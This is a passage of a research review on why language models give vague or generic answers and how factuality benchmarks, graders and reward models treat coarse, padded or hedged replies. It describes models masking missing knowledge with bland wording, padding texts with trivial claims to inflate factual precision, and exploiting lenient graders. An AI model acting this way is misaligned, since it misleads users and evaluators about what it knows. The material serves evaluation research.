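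The "no hedge" category includes both plain statements and answers with weak qualifiers such as "likely" or "generally". Only 2.1% of the wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely". The instructions asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging. The researchers used the lowest reasoning settings available and tested no models from the paid services of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Still, the models rarely mentioned the missing reference, though they had good reason to.

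### What remains of the concealment charge

These findings rule out the simple claim that models generally become vague when they lack knowledge. When asked a short factual question they don't know the answer to, many models give a specific wrong answer with no warning that it may be wrong. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, the assistant also mostly made a false claim when it lacked information.

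But a short question leaves little room for vagueness. The answer to "Where was Leslie Ash born?" has to name a place, and a reply about a place that shaped her early life would obviously evade the question. A request for advice, a review or an explanation doesn't specify which facts the answer must contain, so a model can leave out whatever it doesn't know and no one will mark the omission as an error. A test made up of short questions can't detect this, whatever guessing rates it measures.

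A model that tends to guess on short questions can still give incomplete answers to longer ones. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol guessed on more than half of the AA-Omniscience questions it missed. The model also scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's test of answering questions about software, because it was more likely to omit key facts. The cause of the omissions is unknown, and an incomplete answer is not necessarily vague.

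Models also make unsupported claims in longer texts, as gpt-oss-120b did in its biographies in the trial by Goren and colleagues. But a biography normally contains dates, places and titles, so it calls for specific claims much as a short question does. The generic reviews and business advice in the studies described earlier are a different kind of writing, in which a reader can't point to a particular missing date.

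The argument about incentives predicts bold guesses on a short test, but it can also predict vague prose under a different grader. For open-ended requests, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* suggests counting a response as an error if it contains one or more falsehoods, perhaps with degrees of error depending on how many. If such a grader gave no credit for informativeness, it would create the incentive described earlier to say little.

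A model can give vague answers and invent details in the same conversation, as with the hypothetical chatbot that named a different part of the bridge each time the user pressed it. So even if a model invents details, its earlier vague answers may still have hidden missing knowledge.

To find out whether invention or masking is more common, researchers could adapt the test suggested earlier for reviews and business advice. They could ask one model short questions about famous and obscure people to see which facts it lacks, then ask it to describe each person's work. If the model usually invents details when it lacks facts, its descriptions of obscure people should be as detailed as those of famous people, but less accurate. If it usually masks, its descriptions of obscure people should contain fewer details and more phrases that would fit anyone, with no mention of what is missing.

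## The case that bland answers come from habit and not from ignorance

The earlier views concern what a model does when it lacks a fact or is unsure of one. Supporters of the fourth view think a model often has the specific answer but gives a bland one because its training made bland wording more likely. If they are right, a model should be about as bland on famous people as on obscure ones, and it should give correct details as soon as someone asks.

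### Dialogue systems that said "I don't know"

The idea predates ChatGPT. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) reported in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* that neural dialogue systems trained on large collections of conversations tended to give safe, commonplace replies such as "I don't know" whatever the user had written.

Researchers traced bland answers to the training objective, which favoured the most likely reply to each message. Most people who are asked where they grew up name a place, but they name thousands of different places, so each specific reply is rare, while "I don't know" is worded the same way every time. The most likely single reply can therefore be generic even if nearly all human replies are specific. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) also gives this explanation, noting that generic replies are common in conversational data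 and that each specific alternative is rare.

Li and colleagues' remedy penalizes replies that are likely whatever the message:

score = log p(reply | message) − λ log p(reply)

Here p(reply) is the probability of the reply when the message is unknown, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. At λ = 0, the system picks the most likely reply. At λ = 1, the score measures how much more likely the message makes the reply, a quantity called mutual information.

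The table applies the formula to the message "Where did you grow up?", with invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

| Reply | p(reply given message) | p(reply) | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0.02 | 0.01 | −3.91 | −1.61 |
| "In a village near Leeds" | 0.005 | 0.00001 | −5.30 | 0.46 |

"I don't know" is four times as likely as "In a village near Leeds", but the message only doubles the probability of "I don't know", while it makes the specific reply 500 times more likely. The specific reply ranks higher once λ exceeds about 0.2.

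Bayes' rule gives another version of the score, which ranks the replies in the same order:

(1 − λ) log p(reply | message) + λ log p(message | reply)

The last term measures how easily someone could guess the message from the reply. *Teaching Machines to Converse* points out that "I don't know" could answer almost anything, so it gives little clue about what the question was. This is close to this report's definition of a generic answer.

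The formula doesn't depend on whether a reply is true. A dialogue system did not grow up anywhere, so the village near Leeds is an invented answer that fits the question. The diagnosis explains why a system passes over a specific reply that it rates as plausible, but it doesn't show that the system knew anything. The reply "I don't know" doesn't show ignorance either, because the system produced it out of habit.

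### Two correct words, one more specific

*Can Language Models Be Specific?* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2022) examines the same tendency in factual statements. The researchers gave models sentences with a blank, such as "Toronto is located in ___", and compared the probabilities of two correct answers, "Ontario" and "Canada". Their test has more than 20,000 pairs of answers, covering birthplaces, occupations, locations, categories and parts of things.

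A model with no preference would rank the more specific word higher half the time. The five models Huang and colleagues tested, GPT-2 and two versions each of BERT and RoBERTa, did so in 57% to 63% of cases on average. For locations, none exceeded 50%. When the researchers blanked out "Toronto" as well, the models favoured the more specific location only 4% to 23% of the time. The researchers suggest that a single coarse answer collects the probability of many specific ones. "I don't know" had a similar advantage over any one town.

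Changing the prompt made the models more specific without any further training. The template "Toronto is located in ___, which is located in ___" raised the larger RoBERTa model's average preference for the specific word in the first blank from 59% to 75%. Adding ten examples with specific answers to the prompt raised GPT-2's average from 57% to 65%. Some of the generality therefore came from the wording of the request.

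But the added clause barely changed how often the correct specific word was among a model's ten most likely words. It mainly made the models favour a province over a country, and the test never included a wrong province as an option. These models are also very small by current standards. Srinivas and colleagues found that larger models preferred specific completions even when those completions were wrong.

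### Training for informativeness

In *InFact*, Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025) assume that a model may know a more informative answer than the one it gives. For example, a model asked where Barack Obama was born may answer "United States" although it can also name Honolulu and the hospital, perhaps because Obama's name appears near the country's name far more often in the training text. This one example doesn't establish how often this happens.

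Their training method uses 3,000 questions, each with correct answers at several levels of informativeness. A third come from GRANOLA, and the rest have several correct answers, for which a longer list counts as more informative. In the first stage, the model answers each question. If it is right but not at the most informative level, it trains on an answer one level higher. If it is wrong, it trains to say that it doesn't know. In the second stage, the model learns to prefer answers that earn a higher reward:

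- 1/√*j* for a correct answer at level *j*, where level 1 is the most informative
- 0 for abstaining
- −1 for a wrong answer

This reward sometimes favours a less detailed answer. In the earlier example, the average rewards for answering Clapham, London and England are −0.40, 0.02 and 0.42. A model that correctly estimated each answer's chance of being right would therefore say "England".

Cohen and colleagues report results for five open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the models' GRANOLA scores before and after training. The last column is informativeness divided by accuracy, which gives the average credit for each correct answer.

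| Model | Accuracy (%) | Informativeness (%) | Credit per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 45.1 → 56.7 | 37.5 → 51.9 | 0.83 → 0.92 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.3 → 62.6 | 42.9 → 56.8 | 0.84 → 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.1 → 74.8 | 53.4 → 64.2 | 0.87 → 0.86 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.9 → 72.5 | 53.9 → 64.1 | 0.90 → 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.5 → 68.8 | 51.7 → 60.7 | 0.93 → 0.88 |

Informativeness rose for every model, but wrong answers score zero on it, so it also rises when a model is simply right more often. The credit per correct answer rose only for the two smallest models. For the other three, the gain came from more correct answers, which were on average slightly less specific than before. (The division assumes that the paper uses both scores as GRANOLA defines them. One variant's results don't quite fit this, so the ratios are approximate.)

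Questions with several correct answers provide better evidence of unused knowledge. On one such set, QAMPARI, training raised the share of the correct answers that Llama-3.1-8B listed from 8.9% to 17.4%, while the share of its listed answers that were correct stayed at about 22%. The test questions were separate from the training questions, so many of the extra answers were probably already stored in the model. Llama-3.1-8B was a base model, so preference training can't have caused its short lists.

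Cohen and colleagues also found that the training improved factuality. On the trivia test TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 53.5% to 70.1%, but the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 53.5% to 47.2%. These figures imply that the model declined about a third of the questions and that wrong answers fell from 46.5% of all questions to about 20%. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning to abstain, which the method teaches directly, rather than from being more informative.

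The researchers also examined 200 mistakes that remained after training. The original model had been wrong in 84% of these cases too, and they attribute this mostly to missing knowledge.

### Typical wording and preference training

Models could also pick up a habit of blandness from the people whose judgments guide preference training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people favour familiar-sounding text, a tendency they call *typicality bias*. They took 6,874 pairs of answers, where raters had marked both answers to the same prompt as equally correct, and measured how probable each answer was under a base model. Raters tended to score the more probable answers as more helpful.

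They model the reward as true usefulness plus α times the log-probability of the answer under the base model, and estimate α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. In theory, training on such a reward raises the base model's probabilities to the power

γ = 1 + α/β

where β is the strength with which training holds the model near its starting point. Suppose two answers are equally useful and the base model gives one twice the probability of the other. If γ is 3, the trained model will give it eight times the probability.

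This process would make models more generic if generic wording is more typical, but Zhang and colleagues measured variety, not specificity. In their main illustration, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee tells the same one each time, in which the coffee goes to the police because it "got mugged". The answers lack variety even though the joke is quite specific.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured specificity in *PRISM-X* and found the opposite of what the habit view predicts. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on people's ratings of chatbot replies, then had 530 of those people compare the trained models with the original. GPT-5.4 scored the replies for specificity from 1 (generic platitudes) to 10 (concrete, tailored content). Replies from the trained models scored 0.46 points higher than those from models without this training. Among replies of the same length, each extra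 point of specificity was associated with participant ratings about 4.9 points higher out of 100, the largest effect of the four traits analyzed.

The original model had already been through Meta's own preference training, so the study shows only what a further round did. The trained models also wrote longer replies, which have more room for detail, and the specificity score doesn't measure whether the details are true. Still, preference training doesn't have to make a model bland.

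### Questions that leave out what a specific answer needs

Sometimes an answer is vague because the question leaves out information the model needs. A model may know a great deal about laptops and still be unable to recommend one to a user who mentions no budget or purpose.

Baek, Lee and Shin (2026), in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, examined 16,447 requests for advice from public collections of chatbot conversations. They sorted the requests by how users expressed them, and a language model rated the specificity of the recommendations from 1 to 5. Recommendations averaged 3.55 for users who set out detailed requirements and 2.76 for users who described their situation briefly and vaguely. The chatbots asked the second group a clarifying question only 11.9% of the time.

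Another group of users wrote long messages with little usable information. They received an average of 0.8 options, compared with about 4 for users with ordinary requests, and got a direct answer only 19% of the time. The chatbots asked them for clarification in 8.1% of cases, about as often as they asked the users with ordinary requests. These are associations, and the groups may have wanted different things. Still, the results suggest that some advice is bland because users leave out information and chatbots habitually reply when asking a question would be more useful.

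Models that lack context sometimes give a precise wrong answer instead of a vague one. In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about Indian mutual funds, many of which have several correct answers. For example, one fund returned 14.72% a year under one plan and 13.97% under another. In one experiment, a lookup tool returned a single, ambiguously named figure that was not the one the user had asked for. Seven of the eight models were wrong in 69% to 90% of their answers, usually because they gave that figure anyway.

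### How to tell habit from ignorance

Testing whether a bland answer comes from habit requires finding out what else the model can produce. Search tools should be off during these tests so the model can't look up facts it doesn't know.

The simplest test is to ask for specifics, as the user did in the earlier example of the rebuilt bridge. If the fact is hard to guess and the question doesn't reveal it, a correct reply is good evidence that the model knew it, but doesn't show why the first answer left it out. The reason may be habit, low confidence in the detail, or a user's request for a short summary. A wrong reply is weaker evidence of ignorance, because a model can miss a fact under one wording and find it under another. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, putting examples in the prompt helped models find correct words they had otherwise missed.

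Asking the same question in many new conversations shows whether the detail is stable. Scattered answers suggest guessing, as with the chatbot that named a different part of the bridge each time. Repeated answers are harder to interpret. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a finding by Liu that, after preference training, 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions drew answers that all meant the same thing. A model trained this way could repeat a guess or a popular misconception as consistently as a fact. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models instead vary too much, which could make them look more ignorant than they are.

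Repeating the original, open request also helps. If some of the replies include the correct detail, the model can produce it without being asked for it specifically, so ignorance doesn't explain why the other replies leave it out.

When a question is incomplete, the observer can supply the missing context. *Wrong with Confidence* gives a good example, although it concerns wrong answers, not vague ones. In 469 cases, the same model answered both the complete and the incomplete version of a question. In 97 of these it was right only on the complete version, and in 20 only on the incomplete one. Geronimo's name doesn't reveal his tribe, so a model that names the tribe once it is told the chief is Geronimo has probably drawn on its own knowledge.

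The added context must not contain the answer. When the lookup tool in the mutual-fund study returned every candidate figure with a clear label, three models' errors fell from 96 out of 126 answers to 7. But the tool's output now included the correct figure, so the improvement is little evidence of what the models knew. For the laptop question, the observer could add a budget and a purpose but no product names. If the model then recommends a suitable machine, its first reply was bland because it lacked context. If it still answers only that the best laptop depends on the user's needs, the cause could be either habit or ignorance, and the next step is to ask it to name three laptops.

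All of these tests depend on checking the details, because a model pressed for specifics will often invent them. The observer should also allow for lucky guesses. If *s* is the share of follow-up questions the model answers correctly, and *g* is the chance of guessing correctly without knowing the fact, the share it really knew is about

(*s* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

To estimate *g*, the observer could ask the same questions about invented people with similar names and count how often the answers happen to match the facts about the real people.

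None of the studies above applied this whole procedure to bland answers from a current assistant. Suppose someone tried it on 100 bland answers, and the model then supplied the correct detail for 64 of them, with a 10% chance of guessing correctly when it lacked the detail. About 4 of the 64 would be lucky guesses, so the model would have had about 60 of the details all along. The other 40 or so bland answers could be masking missing knowledge, except any that disclosed the gap.

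## Whether accuracy scores hide vague answers

Developers usually compare models by accuracy, and few question a model about its vague answers one by one. How vague answers affect an accuracy score depends on how the grader scores a reply such as "England" when the question is where Leslie Ash was born.

### Three ways to grade a coarse answer

A grader can count a correct but imprecise answer as right, wrong or not attempted. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions about where people were born. Model A always names a town, and is right 40 times and wrong 60 times. Model B names the right town 20 times, gives only the country, correctly, 60 times and is wrong 20 times.

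| Grade for a correct country | Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (strict grading) | Accuracy | 40% | 20% |
| Right (lenient grading) | Accuracy | 40% | 80% |
| Not attempted | Accuracy on attempted questions | 40% | 50% |
| Not attempted | Accuracy on all questions | 40% | 20% |
| Not attempted | F-score | 40% | 29% |
| Not attempted | Right minus wrong | −20 | 0 |

Model A scores 20 points higher than the other model under strict grading and 40 points lower when the same answers are graded leniently. If coarse answers count as not attempted, the ranking depends on which score the developer quotes.

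Each rule also gives coarse answers the same grade as a quite different kind of answer. Under strict grading, Model B could replace its 60 countries with invented towns and get the same score. If coarse answers count as not attempted, it could replace them with "I don't know" and get the same score. Under lenient grading, it could answer "somewhere on Earth" to every question and score 100%.

Lenient grading can also exaggerate the difference in what two models know. Edmonton is a district of London, so a model that gives it as Ash's birthplace has the right city and country but gets no credit for either. If 45 of Model A's 60 wrong towns were in the right country, Model A would have the country right for 85 people, while Model B has it right for at least 80. The gap between their lenient scores of 40% and 80% would then mostly reflect how specific their answers were.

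### The rules that tests use

SimpleQA counts a correct but coarse answer as not attempted. This is fairly reasonable because Wei and colleagues told the question writers to ask "which city" instead of "where", and "what year" or "what date" instead of "when", so a country or a decade is plainly less specific than the question requires.

In the published results, the "not attempted" grade can cover most of a model's replies. Two small models from 2024, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, had almost the same F-score, 8.2 and 8.6. But GPT-4o mini got 90.5% of the questions wrong, while Haiku got only 19.6% wrong and had another 75.3% graded as not attempted. Most of Haiku's "not attempted" replies may have been refusals, but the figures don't separate refusals from correct but incomplete answers.

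The F-score does little to discourage guessing. If a model attempts A of N questions and gets C right, the formula given earlier simplifies to

F = 2C / (N + A)

One more guess with a chance *p* of being right adds, on average, 2*p* to the top of the F-score fraction and 1 to the bottom, which raises the score if *p* is greater than F/2. A model with an F-score of 35%, like Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, therefore gains by naming a town instead of a country whenever the town has more than a 17.5% chance of being right. In the earlier example, "Clapham" had a 30% chance, so guessing it would give a higher F-score, on average, than answering "England".

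Graders don't always apply the "not attempted" rule. To check the quality of their questions, Wei and colleagues had another person answer 1,000 of them. They counted seven incomplete answers among this person's mistakes, such as a year where the question asked for a month and year, although such answers are "not attempted" by their own definitions.

Later tests have copied the SimpleQA rule or changed it, sometimes in small ways that matter for coarse answers:

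- *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025) keeps the three SimpleQA definitions, so an incomplete answer without contradictions is not attempted.
- The instructions in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) require numbers to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference. They accept "124k" and "115k" alongside "120k" but mark "100k" as incorrect, although 120,000 rounded to one significant figure is 100,000. A coarser number is thus an error.
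- The instructions in *Cortex* could make "England" an error, as noted earlier, although the paper describes its "not attempted" grade as including insufficiently specific answers.
- *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) is more lenient. Its grader accepts any answer that "matches, implies or covers the correct answer". "England" covers Clapham in the ordinary sense of the word, and the instructions set no limit on how broad an answer may be.

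The hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience doesn't separate partial answers from abstentions, and neither affects the net score. In the launch results reported in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 26%, which implies that it was wrong on about 22% and gave partial answers or none on the other 62%. GPT-5 answered 39% correctly, but its hallucination rate of 81% implies that it was wrong on about 49%. Haiku therefore had the better net score, about −6 against −10, with fewer than half as many correct answers. Readers can't tell from these scores how many of the replies in Haiku's 62% contained partial knowledge.

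### Padding a text with trivial claims

Factual precision favors vague answers more than any of these tests do, because a supported claim raises it even if the reader learns nothing. If 10 of the 20 claims in a biography are supported, its precision is 50%. Adding 20 claims like "She is a person" would raise it to 75% without correcting any errors.

In 2024, Jiang and colleagues used two texts about the French footballer Adil Rami to show that a vague text can score higher on factual precision than an informative one. An ordinary biography, which described his position, style of play and career, scored 81.5%. They then asked for an obviously true and easily verified statement about Rami, repeated in different words. The reply said he was a professional football player, belonged to a football squad and played in a football league, and it scored 100%.

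They also trained two models to write like this. They first wrote sample texts about five people, some made up of trivial claims, such as that one person "won't live forever" and another "has weight", and others of one easy fact repeated many times. They then had Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, produce more texts in both styles, and used these to train Mistral-7B itself and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. The table shows the factual precision of the resulting biographies with and without Core, the researchers' remedy for this kind of inflation.

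| Biographies | Factual precision | Factual precision with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-7B, trivial claims | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B, repeated claims | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial claims | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated claims | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without Core, GPT-2's trivial biographies scored 28 points higher than Mistral-7B's ordinary ones. Stating that someone exists takes no knowledge of the person, but repetition requires at least one true fact to repeat, which may be why GPT-2 did badly at it.

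Trivial claims raise the score most when a model's ordinary answers contain many errors. On medical questions, 83.4% of the claims in Mistral-7B's ordinary answers were supported, and its trivial texts scored only slightly higher, at 83.6%.

Both models learned to pad their texts from examples written for that purpose. The experiment therefore shows a weakness in the score, but it doesn't show that ordinary models pad their texts. However, reinforcement learning can lead models to similar tricks without such examples.

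### How Core selects claims

Core works between the step that splits a text into claims and the step that checks them. It gives more weight to claims that are harder to guess, then selects claims so that none entails another and their total weight is as high as possible. It also requires a minimum share of the selected claims to follow from their source sentences, because the splitting step sometimes makes mistakes.

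Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a short text that calls Rami a professional football player, a centre-forward and part of a football squad. The splitting step produces nine claims, three of which state that he is a football player. Only the claim that he is a centre-forward is wrong, so the text has a factual precision of 89%. Core keeps four of the nine claims, including the wrong one, and the precision falls to 75%.

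Core can also detect when a model hides missing knowledge by listing every possibility. For example, a model might write that a coin landed both heads and tails. If the splitting step turns this into two claims, the text scores 50%, because one of them must be right. But the combined claim is so improbable that Core gives it more weight than the two separate claims together, and keeps only that one. The text then scores zero, because the combined claim is false.

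Jiang and colleagues also tested whether padding could make up for real errors. They started with ordinary biographies that had a factual precision of 54.0%, kept only the supported claims and made each one false with a probability of one half. The altered biographies scored 47.7%. Adding six trivial sentences raised this to 54.2%, slightly above the originals, and adding ten raised it to 57.0%. With Core, the originals scored 49.6% and the altered versions 41.0%. Adding ten trivial sentences raised the latter score only to 42.2%.

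Core removes empty and repeated claims but does not require detail. A claim's weight affects only whether Core keeps it, and the final score is still the share of kept claims that the checker supports. Suppose a biography says only that Leslie Ash is English and an actress. Neither claim entails the other, and neither follows from the fact that she is a person, so Core could keep both and give the biography a score of 100%. A model with little knowledge can therefore still get a high score by making a few safe, general claims.

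### Empty phrases

Text that makes no claim about the subject can also inflate the scores that other automatic checkers give. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, examined six programs that score how consistent a summary is with its source document. They looked for pairs of words that were unusually common in high-scoring summaries, and from these chose the sentence fragment "the document discusses". They also tried a sentence stating that the summary entails information in the document.

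On four of the six programs, these phrases alone scored on average more than 0.2 points higher than the actual summaries. Adding one to the end of a summary typically raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its factual errors did. In one hand-picked example, the statement that water has "structural memory" scored 0.005 by itself and 0.49 with "The document discusses" added.

Core addresses a different problem, in which a checker is right to accept "Adil Rami exists" but the claim should not be counted. Here, a program that gives a higher score for "the document discusses" has misjudged the text, because the phrase adds no claim that could be consistent with the source.

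The empty phrases had little effect on the sixth program, which uses the language model GPT-4o mini to judge the summary. This is reassuring, since many recent tests also use language models as graders. But GPT-4o mini sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. When Ramprasad and Wallace gave it documents chosen to contradict well-known facts, it rated an unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for accurate documents. Even a language model whose scores are little affected by empty phrases can accept a vague answer if it is instructed to.

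### Choosing how broad an answer should be

Conformal linguistic calibration, which Jiang and two of the co-authors of Core proposed in 2025, makes answers broader on purpose. It builds on conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that use questions with known answers to decide how wide a set of possible answers must be to include the right one often enough. Jiang and colleagues start from 100 sampled answers grouped by meaning, as described earlier. In the main experiments the answers came from Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. Turning them into a single, less specific claim takes three more steps:

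1. **Widening.** The set starts with the most common answer and grows to cover at least 20 of the 100 samples, then 30, and so on up to 100. The answers closest in meaning come first. If the most common date for Brexit is 2020, the method adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 occurred more often.
2. **Writing.** GPT-4o writes a claim that fits every answer in the set and none of those outside it. If the set for the largest US city contains Los Angeles and New York but not Chicago, the claim could be that it is "a coastal city".
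3. **Choosing the width.** The researchers measure how often claims of each width are wrong on questions with known answers, and choose a width that meets the target accuracy.

GPT-4o tended to ignore wrong answers when asked to summarize a set of answers as facts. Jiang and colleagues therefore presented the answers as the beliefs of a person who might be mistaken, and told GPT-4o not to correct any mistakes.

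The last step gives a statistical guarantee. Let λ be the number of samples a claim must cover, R(λ) the error rate at that width, and ε the highest error rate the user will accept. For each width, the researchers test the hypothesis that R(λ) is greater than ε. They use only widths for which the data reject this hypothesis, so that

P(R(λ) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the accepted risk that the sample of questions was misleading. The guarantee covers the average error rate on similar questions, not any single answer. It also depends on what the grader counts as an error.

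In one example, the question was where the singer Pepi Litman was born. The most common answer, Kyiv, was wrong. The broader claim that the place was "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine" was also wrong, but dropping "central or eastern" made it correct.

Accuracy rose as the claims grew broader, while a separate measure of informativeness fell steadily. The method worked better than asking Llama to make its answers less specific, which often replaced a name with "someone" or "something". But the broader claims did not always match their sets of answers. One author checked about 50 claims by hand and found that 81% of the sampled answers that fitted a claim belonged to its set.

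### Why the comparison with GPT-4o is not like for like

When its claims were broad enough, the Llama system scored higher on SimpleQA than the 38.2% Wei and colleagues reported for GPT-4o. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it did so by answering less specifically. But the two scores come from different graders.

The new grader checks whether a reply is consistent with the reference answer, and it is instructed not to reject a reply for being too general. "Somebody wrote it" therefore passes as an answer to who wrote *The Great Gatsby*, and "Something" passes when the right answer is "Lion". The instructions are also inconsistent about incomplete answers. In the examples for a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, "Malia" fails because it leaves out Sasha, but "Each of them has a girl's name" passes. Under a later rule, however, "Malia" should pass.

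A fair comparison would let GPT-4o use the same method as the Llama system, which could answer more broadly when its samples disagreed, or would reduce GPT-4o's specific answers to the same level of detail as Llama's. Many of GPT-4o's wrong towns and dates might then count as correct because they fall in the right country or decade. Running its old answers through the new grader would not be enough, because GPT-4o nearly always tried to give the full answer. It left only 1.0% of the questions unattempted, so it had few coarse answers that could gain credit.

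GPT-4o also wrote the broader claims for the Llama system. Its instructions were to summarize Llama's answers faithfully, but working out what those answers had in common still required GPT-4o's own knowledge. The winning system therefore combined Llama, which supplied the original answers, with GPT-4o.

The comparison with abstention is fairer because both methods used the same 100 samples per question and the same confidence measure. As the researchers asked for more caution, accuracy on SimpleQA improved much more with broader claims than with abstention. But the grading favored broader claims, because the grader accepted even "Something" as an answer.

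Jiang and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B to rewrite claims without the 100 samples. Some of its rewrites are sensible. When high confidence was required, it changed a statement that the village of Kadegaon is in the Kolhapur district to say that it is in a district of Maharashtra, India. But it also wrote that the number of one-day internationals played by the cricketer Carl Rackemann "is a positive integer".

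The rewrite mentioned before, that Miguel Díaz was born on "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate", comes from an earlier version of the paper. Core might not remove this claim, because it doesn't follow from Díaz being a person. The sentence also gives no sign that the model was unsure of the date. If the original date was a guess, the rewrite masks this, and a lenient grader would count it as a success.

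Some rewrites replace the original claim with a different one instead of broadening it. The model first changed "Tadashi Imai died in 1999" to say that Imai died between the 1960s and 2000, and then to say that the date of Imai's death "is uncertain or not specifically known". The last version does not follow from the first and could be false. It presents the model's uncertainty as a gap in the historical record, which could discourage a reader from looking up the date.

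### What a report of results should include

Measures of factual precision and lenient grading hide vagueness because they give full credit to claims that are true but vague. Strict grading gives a vague answer the same penalty as an invented one. Counting coarse answers as not attempted denies them credit, but the published totals then combine them with refusals.

The simplest remedy is to publish four counts: specific and right, coarse and right, wrong, and no answer. Model B's would be 20, 60, 20 and 0. Developers who already have a model's replies could get much of this information by grading them twice, strictly and then leniently. The difference between the two scores is the share of correct coarse answers, which is 0 for Model A and 60 points for Model B. Yona and colleagues did much the same when they compared strict and multi-level accuracy.

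A large gap could still come from empty answers, so the report should also give the score of a system that knows nothing about the subject. For short questions, this could be a program that always replies "Something", and for biographies, a model like the GPT-2 trained to write trivial claims. If such a system scores well, accuracy alone is not evidence of knowledge, and the report should also measure how informative the answers are. For long texts, that measure could be factual recall or the coverage measure that Goren and colleagues used.

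The report should also print the grader's instructions, with examples of how it treats borderline replies. Small differences in the instructions' wording determine whether "England" is graded as wrong, right or not attempted, and you can't always tell from the name of the test which instructions the researchers used. For instance, SimpleQA's questions have been used with both the original grader and one that accepts "Somebody wrote it".

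When two models choose different levels of detail, their answers should also be compared at the same level. For birthplaces, a grader could replace every town with its country and count how often each model gets the country right, then count correct towns separately. With the numbers assumed earlier, Model A would lead by 40 to 20 on towns. On countries, Model A would get 85 right and Model B between 80 and 100, depending on how many of Model B's wrong answers were in the right country. Model B could lead by at most 15 points on countries, compared with 40 under lenient grading.

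## Whether preference training rewards vagueness or confidence

Accuracy scores affect which models developers release, but preference training has a more direct influence because it changes the model itself. It could teach a model to mask missing knowledge if reward models give vague answers high scores, or to invent details and stop admitting ignorance if they score confident answers higher. Research from 2025 and 2026 gives some support to both possibilities, but the evidence that reward models penalize hedges is stronger than the evidence that they reward vagueness.

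### Testing reward models on pairs of answers

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* examines how reward models and people choose between a vague answer and a more specific one to the same question. Its 100 test questions are about natural language processing research, such as how researchers have studied generating clarifying questions. People wrote 78 of the questions, and the researchers generated the other 22. The researchers chose scientific questions because these need precise answers, so a preference for vague answers would be a clear flaw.

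GPT-4o produced each pair in three steps:

1. It answered the question.
2. It rewrote this answer to be more general.
3. It rewrote the general version to be more precise and concrete, at about the same length.

The test compares the results of steps 2 and 3. Both are rewrites, so a preference for one is less likely to come from a side effect of rewriting, such as smoother wording.

Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored the pairs. All four were trained on Skywork, a collection of 80,000 preference pairs. On average, they scored the vague version higher in about 61% of pairs and disagreed with the human majority in more than half. People chose the vague version much less often, although the paper shows their share only in a bar chart without numbers. Three general-purpose models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also differed from people, most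 on vagueness and length.

These figures don't show a strong preference for vagueness. With 100 pairs, a share of 61% for a single model would have a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 71%. The disagreement rate adds little evidence, because a program that ignored the answers and picked the vague version at random 61% of the time would also disagree with people in more than half of the pairs if people usually preferred the specific version. The results do show that the reward models were poor at recognizing a difference that mattered to the human judges.

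Those judges were three of the paper's authors, because the questions about vagueness required specialist knowledge. For the other features, such as length and jargon, the researchers recruited participants online. The three authors agreed moderately well, scoring 85.7% on a scale where three people choosing at random would average 75%. They knew what the study was about and could probably tell which answer was meant to be vague. A student new to the field, or the raters who supply ordinary preference data, might have preferred some of the general answers.

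### Vagueness or breadth?

In step 2, GPT-4o is instructed to be vague and also to write "an overview that sounds comprehensive" by touching briefly on a wider range of topics. Step 3 then calls for more depth on the most relevant topic. The vague answers therefore also cover more topics than the specific ones.

These two properties can vary separately, as the table shows with invented answers to a question about the benefits of exercise.

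| | One benefit | Several benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | "It reduces fat around the organs, which lowers the risk of diabetes." | "It reduces fat around the organs, lowers blood pressure and strengthens bones." |
| Vague | "It is good for your weight." | "It is good for your weight, your health and your well-being." |

The test compares answers like the one at the top left with answers like the one at the bottom right. A reward model that scored the latter higher might be rewarding vagueness, or it might be rewarding broader coverage despite the vagueness. Comparing the two answers in the right-hand column would distinguish these explanations. Some of the questions also invite an overview, since someone who asks how a whole research field has studied a problem may reasonably want to hear about more than one approach.

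Formatting may matter too. In the paper's example, the vague answer is a list of eight headings with a few words after each, while the specific answer is in paragraphs. Reward models in the same study strongly favoured lists.

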